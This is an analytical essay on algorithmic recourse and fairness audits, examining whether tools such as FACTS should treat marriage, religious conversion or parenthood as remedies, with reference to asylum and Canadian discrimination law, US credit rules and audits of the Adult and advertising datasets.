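Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe wording that could separate disclosing a change from recommending it. They propose an upper limit on the effort a remedy may require. If even the easiest remedy exceeds it, the institution still tells the applicant what that remedy is, but only to explain why recourse may not be worth pursuing. A lender could similarly disclose the effect of marriage outside its list of recommended steps. But it should not use effort to decide when to do this. Marrying takes no extra effort for someone with a wedding already booked, so the software would class it as an easy remedy. The designer would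 need a separate label for changes that the lender may disclose but should not recommend.

Alternatively, the lender could ask applicants what changes they already expect. Asking about wedding plans would bring back the intrusion the designer wanted to avoid, so an open question that lets applicants decide what to mention would be better.

### From "cannot change" to "should not be required to change"

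Courts and tribunals have also had to decide how to treat characteristics that people can change but perhaps should not have to. An influential answer comes from *Matter of Acosta* (1985), a decision by the U.S. Department of Justice's Board of Immigration Appeals. The case concerned a taxi driver from El Salvador who sought asylum in the United States after guerrillas threatened members of his taxi cooperative for refusing to join work stoppages.

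US law protects people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a "particular social group". Congress had not defined the last term, so the Board interpreted it by the rule that a general phrase in a list takes its meaning from the specific terms around it. It reasoned that the other four grounds all concern something a person either cannot change or should not have to change. People can abandon a religion or a political opinion, for example, but the law does not require them to do so to escape persecution.

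The Board concluded that members of a social group must share a characteristic that they "cannot change, or should not be required to change". It gave sex, colour and family ties as possible examples, along with past experiences such as former military leadership. It called all such characteristics "immutable", so the word covered both impossible changes and changes that nobody should demand, as an N does in a recourse table. But the Board did say that a characteristic had to be fundamental to a person's identity or conscience to belong in the second category.

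The taxi driver failed this test. He could have avoided the threats by changing jobs or by taking part in the stoppages, and the Board held that refugee law does not guarantee anyone the job of their choice. It acknowledged that having to make such a choice might be unfortunate, but his ability to change still counted against his claim to protection. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano see the same danger in burdensome advice. Once an institution has identified something a person could do, it may hold them responsible for not doing it.

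Marriage would probably count as fundamental under the Board's reasoning, as would having children. Moving house would usually be closer to changing jobs. The test doesn't address consent, the adviser's role or the ability to repay, so it gives only one reason against recommending marriage.

### *Miron v. Trudel* and control over marital status

In *Miron and Valliere v. Trudel et al* (1995), the Supreme Court of Canada considered discrimination based on marital status. John Miron and Jocelyne Valliere lived together. Valliere's car insurance policy extended accident and loss of income benefits to her "spouse", but when Miron claimed after an accident, the insurer refused to pay because the couple were not married. They argued that this violated the equality guarantee in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The Charter names several grounds of discrimination, and courts can add analogous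 ones. The Ontario Court of Appeal had held that marital status was not an analogous ground.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice McLachlin, writing for four of the majority, accepted that people are in theory free to marry or not. But she observed that the law, a reluctant partner, or financial, religious or social constraints may keep people from marrying, so marital status is often outside a person's effective control. In reaching the result, she also considered the dignity of choosing how to live with a partner and the historical disadvantages of unmarried couples.

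Her observation about reluctant partners connects consent to fairness. Miron could not have become Valliere's husband by his own decision, so calling his status a choice would have held him responsible for a decision that required two people. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé, who agreed with the result for different reasons, also wrote that it would be a step backwards to make "unfettered choice" the only framework for assessing cohabitation outside marriage (quoted by the legal research company Alexi).

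The judges also disagreed about relevance, the second of the two conditions that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano place on actionable features. Justice Gonthier, for the four dissenters, reasoned that the benefits were connected with married people's duty to support each other, and that a distinction based on a relevant characteristic is not discriminatory. McLachlin replied that using a relevant characteristic can still be discriminatory. If she was right, showing that marriage predicts repayment would not be enough to justify a lender's use of it.

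The Court changed the policy by reading into it a newer definition of "spouse" that included unmarried partners. The majority did not require the couple to marry.

Canadian courts have since developed the idea of control further. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies, a Canadian research centre, they consider whether a characteristic is beyond a person's control or "changeable only at unacceptable personal cost". As the toy example showed, recourse software can still recommend a change that its cost function rates as very costly. To treat a cost as unacceptable, the designer has to leave the change out of the action set.

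Recognising marital status as a protected ground did not end all legal differences between married and unmarried couples. In *Nouvelle-Écosse (Procureur général) c. Walsh* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a Nova Scotia law that excluded unmarried couples from the rules for dividing property when a marriage ends. The majority reasoned that some couples deliberately avoid the obligations of marriage and that the law should respect their decision. This emphasis on choice is in some tension with McLachlin's emphasis on limited control, but both count against a lender advising applicants to marry, because some cannot and others have already decided against it.

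### What is wrong with immutability as a test

In *Against Immutability* (2015), the legal scholar Jessica Clarke criticised both versions of the test as applied to employment discrimination, including discrimination over obesity, pregnancy and criminal records. Under the older test, courts considered whether a person could change a characteristic, which invited them to judge whether people were to blame for it. Under the newer test, they consider whether the characteristic is too important for anyone to have to change. In Clarke's view, the newer test keeps the judgements about blame and adds contestable judgements about which characteristics are important. She argued that both tests distract from the law's proper aim of combating unreasonable and systemic bias.

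Her criticism applies to lists of actionable features in two ways. Marking marriage as off limits because it is fundamental may suggest that everything else on the list is fair to demand, and that an applicant who fails to change jobs or pay off a debt is at fault. The list also directs attention to the applicant's characteristics, when the problem may be the lender's reasons for using them. But the designer of a recourse tool must still decide what people should have to change, because the software needs an entry for every feature, even when the model is free of bias. A court deciding a discrimination claim could perhaps avoid that question.

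The later history of asylum law suggests that a principle protecting whatever people should not have to change can also shrink in practice if the institution that applies it keeps adding conditions. Smith (2015), in *Searching for Consistency in Asylum's Protected Grounds*, describes the search for an immutable characteristic as the dominant approach in US and foreign law, but notes that the Board of Immigration Appeals had added an inquiry into a group's "social visibility". Nanasi (2021), in *Death of the Particular Social Group*, reports that after the Board imposed its further requirements, by then called social distinction and particularity, it recognized only two new groups in over a decade. Attorneys general in the Trump administration then invalidated both. A lender that controls its own list of excluded features could narrow that list in the same way.

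### The US credit rule

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of marital status. Section 1002.6 of Regulation B requires them to evaluate married and unmarried applicants by the same standards unless another law permits or requires a difference. Lenders also may not treat joint applicants differently because they are married, are unmarried or seem likely to marry.

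US law lets a statistically sound scoring system use age but not marital status, so a lender may not award points for being married, however well marriage predicts repayment. The lender may still consider marital status to establish what it would have a legal right to recover after a default, for instance where state law gives a spouse an interest in a house that the applicant offers as security.

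A lender can count a partner's earnings if the two apply together, and it must use the same standards for joint applicants whether they are spouses, an unmarried couple or friends. An applicant can therefore add a second income without marrying.

Because the ban is in the Act itself, the CFPB could not have lifted it through its 2026 amendments to Regulation B. But the Act covers only credit, so it doesn't determine how insurers or landlords may treat unmarried people.

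### Out of the advice or out of the model

A designer who thinks nobody should have to marry to get a loan can remove marriage from the advice, the model, or both. Ustun and colleagues removed it only from the advice when they worked with credit card data. Their system would never advise applicants to marry, but the model could still give them a lower score for being single.

The toy lender from the first section illustrates this with an unmarried applicant in income band 2 who can rise no higher than band 3. The lender scores all applicants by taking their income band, adding 2 points if they are married, and subtracting 4. To see how each policy affects other people, suppose the lender has 800 applicants, with 100 married and 100 unmarried in each of bands 1 to 4.

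| Lender's policy | Applicant's best attainable score | Advice | Applicants approved at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage in the model and the advice | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | Marry | 400 |
| Marriage in the model only | 3 − 4 = −1 | None | 400 |
| Marriage in neither, same pass mark | 3 − 4 = −1 | None | 200 |
| Marriage in neither, pass mark lowered by one band | 3 − 3 = 0 | Move up one band | 400 |

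If a lender stops suggesting marriage while still using marital status in its decisions, it spares the applicant an improper suggestion but leaves her with no way to get the loan. The lender approves the same people as before. She may even be worse off, since she no longer learns that her marital status played a part.

Deleting marriage from the model doesn't help her either if the lender keeps the same pass mark. Unmarried people gain nothing, and the 200 married applicants in bands 2 and 3 lose their approvals. She gains recourse only if the lender also lowers the pass mark. Total approvals then return to 400, but 100 unmarried people in band 3 have replaced 100 married people in band 2. A lender might object that it has lost useful information about those married applicants, but it can ask for evidence of what marriage was supposed to indicate, such as a second income, and count that for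 everyone.

Without marital status, other features may still carry some of the same information. Ustun and colleagues trained a model on the German credit data without gender, so men and women with identical features got identical predictions. Recourse could still be harder for one gender than the other, even among people with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk. Similarly, a model without marital status might favour people with joint bank accounts or larger households. As with long credit histories and age, Regulation B now treats this as discrimination only if the lender intends the feature as a stand-in for marital status.

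Developers also have a reason to include marriage in the software's private search, even when the lender will never recommend it. Ustun and colleagues suggest that if a person has 16 ways to reverse a decision and 15 of them are legally contestable, the model itself may be contestable. Every route to approval for the toy applicant involves marriage. Running the search both with and without marriage would show the developer that she cannot get the loan without the points for marriage.

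## An income audit that counted marriage as a remedy

An auditor who compares whole groups must also decide whether to count marriage as a remedy. FACTS, the audit tool from Kavouras and colleagues, compares men's and women's recourse in thousands of groups. In one of the three groups they highlight, the tool gave the most extreme possible score for bias against men, based on a single remedy, getting married.

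The researchers write that deciding which attributes people can change, or which are "ethical" to suggest changing, "hides many complications", and they give divorce as an example. They responded by designing measures of fairness that ignore how hard each change is. But those measures still require a list of permitted changes, which for this audit included marriage.

### An income prediction treated as a decision

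The audit uses Adult, a census dataset that records each person's age, work, schooling and household, and whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Kavouras and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a type of linear classifier, on 70 per cent of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then audited its predictions for the other 30 per cent. The model predicted an income of $50,000 or less for 10,205 of those people, and the audit treats those predictions as refusals.

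Nobody in the data had applied for anything. Researchers often use Adult in this way. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for fairness research, loads the dataset with incomes above $50,000 already labelled as "favorable". *Adult Census Dataset*, a page in the documentation for Fairlearn, another toolkit, describes Adult as a popular benchmark, although researchers released newer census datasets in 2021 that were meant to replace it.

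Recourse means less here than in lending. A borrower who turns a refusal into an approval gets a loan, but a woman's salary stays the same if she marries and the model then predicts a high income for her. The model was also right that many of the 10,205 people earned $50,000 or less. The audit is best read as a demonstration of what FACTS would report about a lender's or an employer's model, not as evidence that anyone lost out.

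### How FACTS forms groups and actions

FACTS starts by dividing the people with unfavourable predictions by a protected attribute, in this case sex. It then finds every combination of feature values, such as "full-time, married, clerical job", that at least 1 per cent of these men and at least 1 per cent of these women share. Each combination defines a group. On Adult this produces more than 12,000 groups, many of which overlap.

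To find possible actions, the software repeats the search among people with favourable predictions. Any combination of values that at least 1 per cent of them share becomes a candidate, on the reasoning that copying these people is likely to work. The search produced about 57,000 candidates. Marriage became a remedy automatically, because enough of the predicted high earners were married. The researchers ruled out any decrease in age or education and any change of a value to "unknown".

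FACTS then matches actions to groups, allowing an action to change only features that appear in the group's definition. If the definition mentions age and occupation, the software tries other ages and occupations but never more schooling. Kavouras and colleagues have a good reason for this rule. Everyone in the group starts with the same values for those features, so a given action is counted as taking the same effort for each of them, and a poor measure of that effort affects the men and the women equally.

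Finally, the software applies each action to the records of everyone in the group and runs the model again. The effectiveness of action *a* for group *G* is

eff(*a*, *G*) = (people in *G* whose prediction *a* reverses) ÷ (people in *G*).

FACTS calculates an action's effectiveness separately for women and men. An action that reverses the prediction for 30 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men has an effectiveness of 60 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men.

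### Ways to compare two groups' recourse

Earlier audits usually compared groups by their average cost of recourse, known as burden. Kavouras and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can mislead. A company uses a model to choose employees for promotion, and the model rejects five employees of one race and five of another. The average cost is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, which suggests bias against the second. But a single employee in the second group, with a cost of 6, accounts for the difference. If nobody can realistically manage a cost above 2, then 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second have recourse, which suggests bias against the first.

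The researchers therefore propose six definitions of fair recourse. Some take what they call the micro viewpoint, in which each person chooses the action that suits them best. Others take what they call the macro viewpoint, which applies one action to everyone in the group, as in the audit of saleswomen. Two of the definitions, equal effectiveness and equal choice for recourse, do not include cost.

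The table below gives the definitions and the results for the group in which marriage was the remedy. People in this group are white, aged 41 to 50, never married, and listed in the census as "not in family". Kavouras and colleagues tried more than one threshold or budget for each definition that needs one.

| Definition | Recourse is fair if both sexes have the same... | Result for this group |
|---|---|---|
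| Equal effectiveness | share of people with recourse | Bias against men, 0.11 |
| Equal choice for recourse | number of actions that work for at least 30% | Fair |
| | number of actions that work for at least 70% | Bias against men, 1 |
| Equal effectiveness within budget | share with recourse at a cost of 5 or less | Fair |
| | share with recourse at a cost of 10 or less | Bias against men, 0.11 |
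| | share with recourse at a cost of 18 or less | Bias against men, 0.11 |
| Equal cost of effectiveness | lowest cost that gives 30% recourse | Fair |
| | lowest cost that gives 70% recourse | Bias against men, infinite |
| Fair effectiveness-cost trade-off | share with recourse at every budget | Bias against men, 0.11 |
| Equal conditional mean recourse | average cost among people who have recourse | Fair |

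### Why the score is infinite

For the women in this group, FACTS found that changing marital status and household relationship to "married" reversed 70.49 per cent of the predictions. No action reached 70 per cent for the men. The software assigns an infinite cost when no action reaches the target, so it subtracted the women's finite cost from an infinite one and ranked the group first for unfairness.

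The underlying difference in effectiveness is much smaller, at 0.11, so the best action for the men must have worked for about 59 per cent of them. The group ranks 2,950th when judged by equal effectiveness. Since the model is linear, marrying adds the same number of points to a man's score as to a woman's. The gap arises because more of the women started close enough to the pass mark to reach it with those points.

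Kavouras and colleagues published results for thresholds of 30 and 70 per cent, which they say they chose arbitrarily. Readers can use their figures to work out the results for other thresholds.

| Threshold | Women | Men | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to about 59% | Marriage is enough | Marriage is enough | Fair |
| About 59% to 70.49% | Marriage is enough | Nothing is enough | Infinite bias against men |
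| Above 70.49% | Nothing is enough | Nothing is enough | Fair |

The women only just cleared the threshold. Their figure of 70.49 per cent fits 43 women out of 61. If marriage had reversed the prediction for only 42 of them, the figure would have been 68.85 per cent and neither sex would have had a sufficient action. The tool would then have reported no bias, the best possible score, instead of the worst.

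With so few people, a gap of 0.11 could easily be due to chance. One of the definitions, the fair effectiveness-cost trade-off, comes with a statistical test. It counts a model as fair if the largest gap between the sexes is below

√[−ln(*α*/2) × (*n*₀ + *n*₁) ÷ (2*n*₀*n*₁)],

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of women and men and *α* is the significance level. The published percentages suggest that the group contained about 80 men. With 61 women, 80 men and the usual *α* of 0.05, the limit is about 0.23, or twice the observed gap. By the researchers' own test, then, the model is fair to this group.

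Fan and Wang (2026) argue in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* that the size of a gap should not by itself decide whether anyone intervenes. They use "actionable" to mean that the evidence is strong enough to act on, which differs from its meaning for features. Some of the benchmark audits they analysed had similar gaps but differed in subgroup size and in how uncertain the estimates were. The never-married group is small, and its estimate is uncertain. It is also one of more than 12,000 groups that FACTS compared, so some gaps of this size would turn up even if the model treated the sexes alike. It shares first place with 300 other groups that also have an infinite score.

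Kavouras and colleagues consider the result important because earlier statistical audits had reported only groups with bias against women. They take it as a sign that FACTS can find bias that a coarser division of the population would hide. That may be true in general, but most of their other results show bias against women. When they ranked groups by equal effectiveness, the most unfair tenth included 1,040 groups with bias against women and 39 with bias against men.

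They also repeated the audit of this group with two other kinds of model. With XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, no action was sufficient for either sex, and FACTS printed "No bias". With a simple neural network, marriage reversed the prediction for 72.41 per cent of the women and no action was sufficient for the men, so the score was again infinite. The XGBoost result doesn't show that the sexes had similar chances, because a 70 per cent threshold would have produced the same message if marriage had reversed the prediction for 69 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men.

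### What marriage costs

The definitions that use cost require a number for each change. For most features in Adult, any change of category has a base cost of 1, which FACTS multiplies by a weight. Kavouras and colleagues gave marital status and household relationship a weight of 5 each. Marrying changes both, so it has a total cost of 10, the same as moving into another age bracket.

FACTS gives marriage a cost of 10 only because the census records it in two columns, marital status and household relationship. When a group's definition mentions marital status but not household relationship, FACTS can change only marital status, and the cost is 5. This happened in the researchers' separate audit by race, for a group of divorced people who worked part-time. The cost therefore depends on which attributes the software uses to define the group. Changing one column without the other can also create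 odd records, such as a married person still listed as "not in family".

These figures explain the results for different budgets. With a budget of 5, the never-married group cannot change both columns and the tool finds no difference between men and women, so a low budget has much the same effect as ruling out marriage as a change. With a budget of 10, the group can change both, and the gap of 0.11 appears. Raising the budget to 18 makes no further difference.

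Assigning marriage a higher cost would not be a reliable solution for an auditor who disapproved of counting it. Kavouras and colleagues derived the budgets from the costs. For each group, they found the lowest cost at which at least half the men and half the women had recourse, and then took the 30th, 60th and 90th percentiles of those costs. If marriage is the lowest-cost route for many groups, raising its cost will raise the budgets too. The infinite score wouldn't change whatever cost marriage had for the women, because the men would still have no sufficient action.

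### What happens if the auditor rules marriage out

Kavouras and colleagues did not publish a version of the audit without marriage, so we can only infer from their rules and results what it would have shown.

If the auditor freezes marital status and household relationship, only age and race can change, because actions are limited to the four features that define the group. An auditor would not allow changes to race. Age can rise into the bracket above 50, but this cannot be enough at the 70 per cent threshold, because the women had only one sufficient action, marriage, and the men had none.

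| | Marriage allowed | Marriage ruled out (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Women's best action | Marry: 70.49% | At most, grow older: below 70% |
| Men's best action | Marry: about 59% | At most, grow older: no more than about 59% |
| Verdict at the 70% threshold | Infinite bias against men | No bias |

The verdict changes from most unfair to fair, although the model is the same and the men are no better off. The only difference is that the women have lost the one remedy the tool had found for them. If the auditor also excludes growing older as a remedy, neither sex has any recourse, and every comparison of effectiveness comes out equal. Political philosophers similarly object that some theories of equality count it as an improvement in one respect when the better-off lose something and nobody gains.

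The effect is larger in the audit by race. The group that ranked first for unequal choice was private-sector employees from the United States in their mid-30s to early 40s who had never married, were "not in family" and had no capital gains or losses. White people in the group had 13 actions that worked for at least 30 per cent of them, and non-white people had three, which gave a score of 10. All these actions included getting married. Without marriage, none of the listed actions would remain for white or non-white people, and the score would fall from 10 to 0.

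Auditors, like developers, have a serious reason to keep marriage in their private searches. By changing marital status in the records, the auditor learned that the same changes would help a much larger share of one racial group than of the other. Removing marriage out of respect for people's private lives would hide that difference.

FACTS counts the never-married women as better placed than the men because more of them could get a favourable prediction by marrying. Someone who thinks that nobody should have to marry for this purpose has no reason to regard that as an advantage. An auditor could more accurately report the effect of marriage as a fact about the model, and measure recourse using only changes that an institution could properly ask for.

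The label is even less suitable from the macro viewpoint. Kavouras and colleagues say that the 70 per cent cost measure suits an organisation that wants to help a disadvantaged group but can afford only a few kinds of intervention, and they illustrate this with the never-married group. An organisation could pay for training or offer cheaper loans, but it could not arrange marriages for 61 women and should not try to.

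Freezing marriage would also make these people's prospects look too bleak, because they could still find better-paid work, study or increase their hours. FACTS doesn't test any of these changes for a group whose definition leaves them out, and adding occupation or hours to the definition wouldn't easily solve the problem. The group contains 1.47 per cent of the women with unfavourable predictions and 1.34 per cent of the men, and the minimum is 1 per cent. Any extra condition would have to hold for at least 68 per cent of these women and 75 per cent of these men, which excludes most occupations.

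An auditor who rules out marriage should therefore let the software change features outside the group's definition. The drawback is that an action would no longer be an equally big step for every member, since moving to full-time work is a bigger change for someone who works 10 hours a week than for someone who works 30. But the auditor could then distinguish a group with no recourse from one whose options the software never tried.

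### Do the researchers' safeguards suffice?

Kavouras and colleagues acknowledge that the settings can affect the results. They call their weights indicative and expect experts to replace them. They recommend trying different settings and as many measures as possible, and say responsible use requires auditors to be open about the configuration they chose.

Better weights would improve the measures that use cost but leave the infinite score as it is.

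Running several measures is more helpful. For the never-married group, six of the ten results indicate bias against men and four indicate fairness, which would give an auditor good reason to distrust the infinite score. But all ten rely on the same action set, so even if they had agreed, they would not have shown whether the finding depended on marriage.

Disclosure is the most useful of the three safeguards. Outsiders can work out how the result depends on marriage only because the researchers published their rules, weights and thresholds. But that takes effort, and most readers of an audit will look at the verdict instead. Auditors could save them the work by following Ustun and colleagues' advice to run an audit with and without a given feature, and publishing both results. The Adult audit by sex took about half an hour (1,875 seconds) on ordinary hardware, so a second run would add little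 work.

In their appendix, Kavouras and colleagues go further and wrongly claim that measures which ignore cost are "immune to user influence". The user still decides which features may change, how many people an action must help and the minimum group size. For example, with marital status and household relationship frozen, equal choice for recourse gives both sexes in the never-married group a count of zero at the 70 per cent threshold.

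The researchers worry that a dishonest expert could manipulate the cost function to hide bias. Manipulating the action set is easier and looks more respectable. A lender whose model gave white applicants more routes to approval could declare that the features involved were too personal to change. The disparity would disappear from the audit, and the lender could say it had acted out of respect for its customers. Publishing both versions would expose this.

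### Later tools and audits

The version of FACTS in AIF360 makes such a comparison easy because an auditor can list the features that may change or those that may not. By default, however, every feature may change and has a weight of 1, so marriage counts as a remedy unless the auditor excludes it. With these weights, marrying has a recourse cost of 2, while a new occupation has a recourse cost of 1.

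Other defaults would also have affected the result for the never-married group. At the default threshold of 50 per cent, the group would have counted as fair, because marriage works for more than half of each sex. The default budget of 0.5 is too small to change any category, so nobody could marry or change occupation, and a comparison based on such changes would show no difference between men and women. The toolkit can also hide groups that show no bias. An auditor who froze marriage and used this option would not see the never-married group, and so would not learn that neither sex had a sufficient action.

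The source code of humancompatible.explain, a later package that includes FACTS, has the same defaults for frozen features and weights. It also appears to leave a filter for infeasible actions switched off, so users may need to check that the package does not recommend impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

Other audits also depend on a list of permitted changes. Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup fairness based on shared counterfactuals*, argue that the effort needed to reverse a decision is a poor measure of fairness if people cannot make the changes involved. In their method, the auditor enters by hand which features can change and in which direction. Sex and race are fixed, and age and education can only rise. Yet they name marital status first in a list of things a loan applicant might be told to change, and they don't discuss whether such advice would be appropriate.

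Their results on Adult include a group of 60 divorced white men aged 25 to 60. The men were well educated and had capital gains, but reversing their predictions took slightly more change than it did for white people, men or this age range as a whole. Kuratomi and colleagues suspect that the model gives too much weight to divorce. They had restricted the audit to people who earned more than $50,000 and whom the model had misclassified. These men already have the income that the model fails to predict, so the model needs to change, and advising them to remarry would be absurd. The researchers did not test their suspicion by rerunning the audit with marital status fixed.

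*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of arbitrary thresholds. Its method links two records if a person could get from one to the other by a small, feasible change. People have recourse if a chain of these links leads to a record with a favourable prediction. The method then measures the share of each group that has recourse at a range of levels of effort, instead of at one cut-off. Such a measure would not jump sharply at 70 per cent, so one woman's result could not have changed a verdict of fair into an infinite score.

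Even so, Fragkathoulas and colleagues take the feasible changes as given, and their experiments compare only people who have at least one feasible way to reverse the prediction. Equal conditional mean recourse, the last definition in FACTS, also leaves out everyone who has none. If an auditor rules out marriage, people whose only recourse was marriage drop out of both comparisons, and the averages for those who remain may look equal. To show the effect of ruling it out, the auditor has to report how many women and how many men have no recourse left.

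## Religion, parenthood and nationality: how prices on personal change shape an audit

An auditor who is reluctant to rule out a personal change, or to treat it like any other, can allow it but penalise it heavily. Kavouras and colleagues did this with marriage in their income audit. In a second audit, on advertising, they also let people change religion and become parents. For one group aged 55 to 64, the tool lists a single action that combines giving up home ownership, becoming a parent and adopting Christianity, with an effectiveness of 100 per cent for both sexes.

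### What the weights imply

The advertising audit uses a dataset that IBM published on bias in advertising. Kavouras and colleagues trained a logistic regression on it and compared how men and women could reverse the 273,773 unfavourable predictions it made on the test data. They don't explain what a person would gain from a favourable prediction. They treated every feature except sex as a set of categories and set the cost of any move between categories to the feature's weight.

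| Feature | Cost of any change |
|---|---|
| Age bracket | 10 |
| Religion | 5 |
| Parenthood | 3 |
| Income bracket | 3 |
| College education | 3 |
| Politics | 2 |
| Area (urban or rural) | 2 |
| Home ownership | 1 |

By these weights, becoming a parent is as hard as getting a college education, and changing religion is as hard as becoming a parent and moving to the country. Each weight is the same in both directions, and the tool's rules would let a parent stop being one, a change with a weight of 3. The weight for parenthood also doesn't depend on age, although few women aged 55 to 64 can bear a child and most of them could become parents only through adoption or a partner's children.

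Everyone in that group has "Unknown" recorded for religion, area, income and politics. Most values in the dataset are missing, and the researchers kept "Unknown" as a category. A change from "Unknown" to "Christianity" could therefore mean that someone converted, or only that the advertiser learned what they already believed. In the published results, otherwise identical actions are equally effective whether they specify "Christianity" or "Other", so the model may respond mainly to whether a religion is recorded. If so, the audit applies the weight of 5 for converting to a change that may not require anyone to convert.

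In their audit of the German credit data, Kavouras and colleagues gave all 20 features a weight of 1, including sex, age and foreign-worker status. Ceasing to be a foreign worker therefore has the same cost as getting a telephone. The cost of a numerical change is its share of the feature's range, so if ages run from 20 to 67, growing ten years older has a cost of about 0.21, compared with 1 for the telephone. The weight for sex has no effect because FACTS changes only features that men and women in a group have in common, but this restriction doesn't rule out changes to foreign-worker status. In the income audit, the researchers gave native country a weight of 4, the same as occupation, although nobody can change where they come from.

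On the same German data, Ustun and colleagues hold age, foreign-worker status and being single constant. Their published model adds 0.33 to a foreign worker's score, so if that feature were actionable, the software could advise other refused applicants to become foreign workers.

### Where prices come from

The weights in FACTS come from the researchers' own judgement. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert could rate the difficulty of changing each feature against a baseline feature. The expert then has to decide how much harder one change is than another, even when the two are very different. A weight of 5 for religion and 1 for home ownership means that converting counts as five times as hard as giving up a house. An advantage of explicit weights is that anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute.

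Other tools calculate prices from the data. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for recommendations that would still work if a lender replaced its model with another of similar accuracy. Their software lets users fix features or limit their range. Among the changes that remain, it looks for the smallest, measured by the distance between the person's old and new records. One version of this distance, for data that mix numbers and categories, is

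distance = √[sum of squared numerical changes + sum of *u*ⱼ for each category changed],

where each numerical change is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values vary, and *u*ⱼ is an optional weight. A designer who uses this version still has to decide what a change of category should cost. The simpler version squares and adds all the changes as if every feature were a number.

Percentiles can also be used to measure how difficult a change is. Ustun and colleagues, for example, use the largest percentile shift for audits. By default, this measure treats a shift of one percentile as equally difficult for every feature.

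The methods even rank religions differently by how hard they would be to join. Suppose a dataset records membership of a religion as 0 or 1, and a share *p* of the population belongs to it. The column's standard deviation is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], so joining is a change of 1/√[*p*(1 − *p*)] standard deviations. The percentile shift is *p*.

| Share who belong to the religion | Advertising audit's weight | Standard deviations | Percentile shift |
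|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 5 | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 5 | 7.1 | 0.02 |

Joining a small religion is rated harder than joining a large one when difficulty is measured by distance, but easier when it is measured by percentiles. Neither measure depends on what the person believes or what their family would think.

Because the percentile measure counts only the largest shift, a religious conversion can also add nothing to the cost. If someone must raise their income by 30 percentiles and also join a religion with 10 per cent of the population, the cost is 0.30, the same as for the income rise alone. Ustun and colleagues propose a different function for choosing recommendations. It adds up changes on a logarithmic scale, to reflect the idea that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. But applied literally to a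 yes-or-no feature, this function gives any change to "yes" an infinite cost, whether the change is getting a telephone or converting, because nobody ranks above "yes".

Any finite price on religious conversion implies that a person would convert if every other route to approval cost more. This may describe some people reasonably well, since some do convert for practical reasons, such as to marry. It doesn't describe someone who would not convert for any loan. As with marriage, an audit can represent that person only by leaving the change out of the action set.

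The weight assigned to a change can also determine whether an audit finds bias. Another group in the advertising audit consists of people aged 55 to 64 with incomes below $100,000 and no recorded religion. The only actions listed for them are changes of religion, which work for 9.86 per cent of the women and none of the men. Kavouras and colleagues report that the model is fair to this group with a budget of 1 but biased against men with a budget of 5, which equals the weight on religion. If the weight were 6, the audit would find the model fair with a budget of 5 as well.

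### Counting actions instead of pricing them

Kavouras and colleagues recommend equal choice for recourse, a definition that counts sufficiently effective actions, when assigning costs would be difficult or unethical. The count needs no weights, but it depends on which actions the auditor allowed. It also implies a cost for each action. They state that the definition treats all actions as equivalent and equally costly for everyone, which means that changing religion counts as much as selling a house.

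The group mentioned at the start of this section, childless home owners aged 55 to 64, shows how much an audit depends on which actions it allows. With the threshold at 70 per cent, FACTS found ten sufficient actions for the men and six for the women. This gap of four tied the group with 383 others for the highest bias against women.

Both sexes can reverse the prediction by giving up home ownership and becoming parents. FACTS counts this as six actions because the change can come with or without an income below $100,000, and with Christianity, another religion or no change of religion. The men's four extra actions combine becoming a parent with an urban or rural area and either Christianity or another religion.

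| Which actions count | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in the published list | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| "Christianity" and "Other" treated as one change | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| None that change religion | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| None that change parenthood | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If changes of religion are ruled out, the gap disappears. FACTS would already have tested the men's extra actions without the change of religion, because any part of a common combination of values is at least as common as the whole. Those shorter actions are not on the list, so they must have worked for fewer than 70 per cent of the men.

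The count also depends on how finely the data divide each feature, as the second row of the table shows. If the advertiser had recorded four religions and each had the same effect, the men would have had eight extra actions instead of four, although their situation would be no different. In one of the income audits, marrying with a capital gain of $7,298 and marrying with a capital gain of $7,688 likewise counted as separate actions.

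The measures that use cost give very different results for this group. The lowest-cost action has a cost of 4 for both sexes, 1 for giving up the house and 3 for becoming a parent, whereas each of the men's extra actions has a cost of 10. Seven of the nine published results for the group therefore show no bias, and the two that show bias are counts of actions. The extra actions might still matter to a man who wanted to keep his house, but he would have to become a parent and change his recorded religion.

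Even so, the model almost certainly uses sex. A model that ignored it would make the same prediction for a man and a woman with otherwise identical records. In this group, becoming a parent, having a rural area on file and adopting Christianity works for all the men but fewer than 70 per cent of the women. The group contains at least 6,000 people, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Its members also share seven of the eight features in the table of weights and can differ only in the eighth, college education.

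Ruling out changes of religion would hide that evidence, just as ruling out marriage hid a racial difference in the income audit. But the auditor can find it more directly by switching each person's recorded sex and checking whether the prediction changes. This avoids treating conversion as an opportunity that only men have.

The recount covers only one group. When Kavouras and colleagues ranked the advertising groups by the share of people with recourse, the most unfair tenth included 123 groups with bias against women and none with bias against men. Those results rely on the same permitted changes, so it would take a second run to find out how many depend on religion or parenthood.

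### Equal average costs

An auditor might instead compare the average effort each group needs. In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) consider recourse fair if the refused members of each group are, on average, equally far from approval.

Gupta and colleagues explain why a lender can't make average costs similar across groups just by changing its advice. Suppose the lowest-cost action costs 2 for men and 4 for women. The lender could recommend a higher-cost action to men, but they would be free to choose the lower-cost one. Gupta and colleagues therefore adjust the model during training, so that people's lowest-cost actions have similar average costs in each group.

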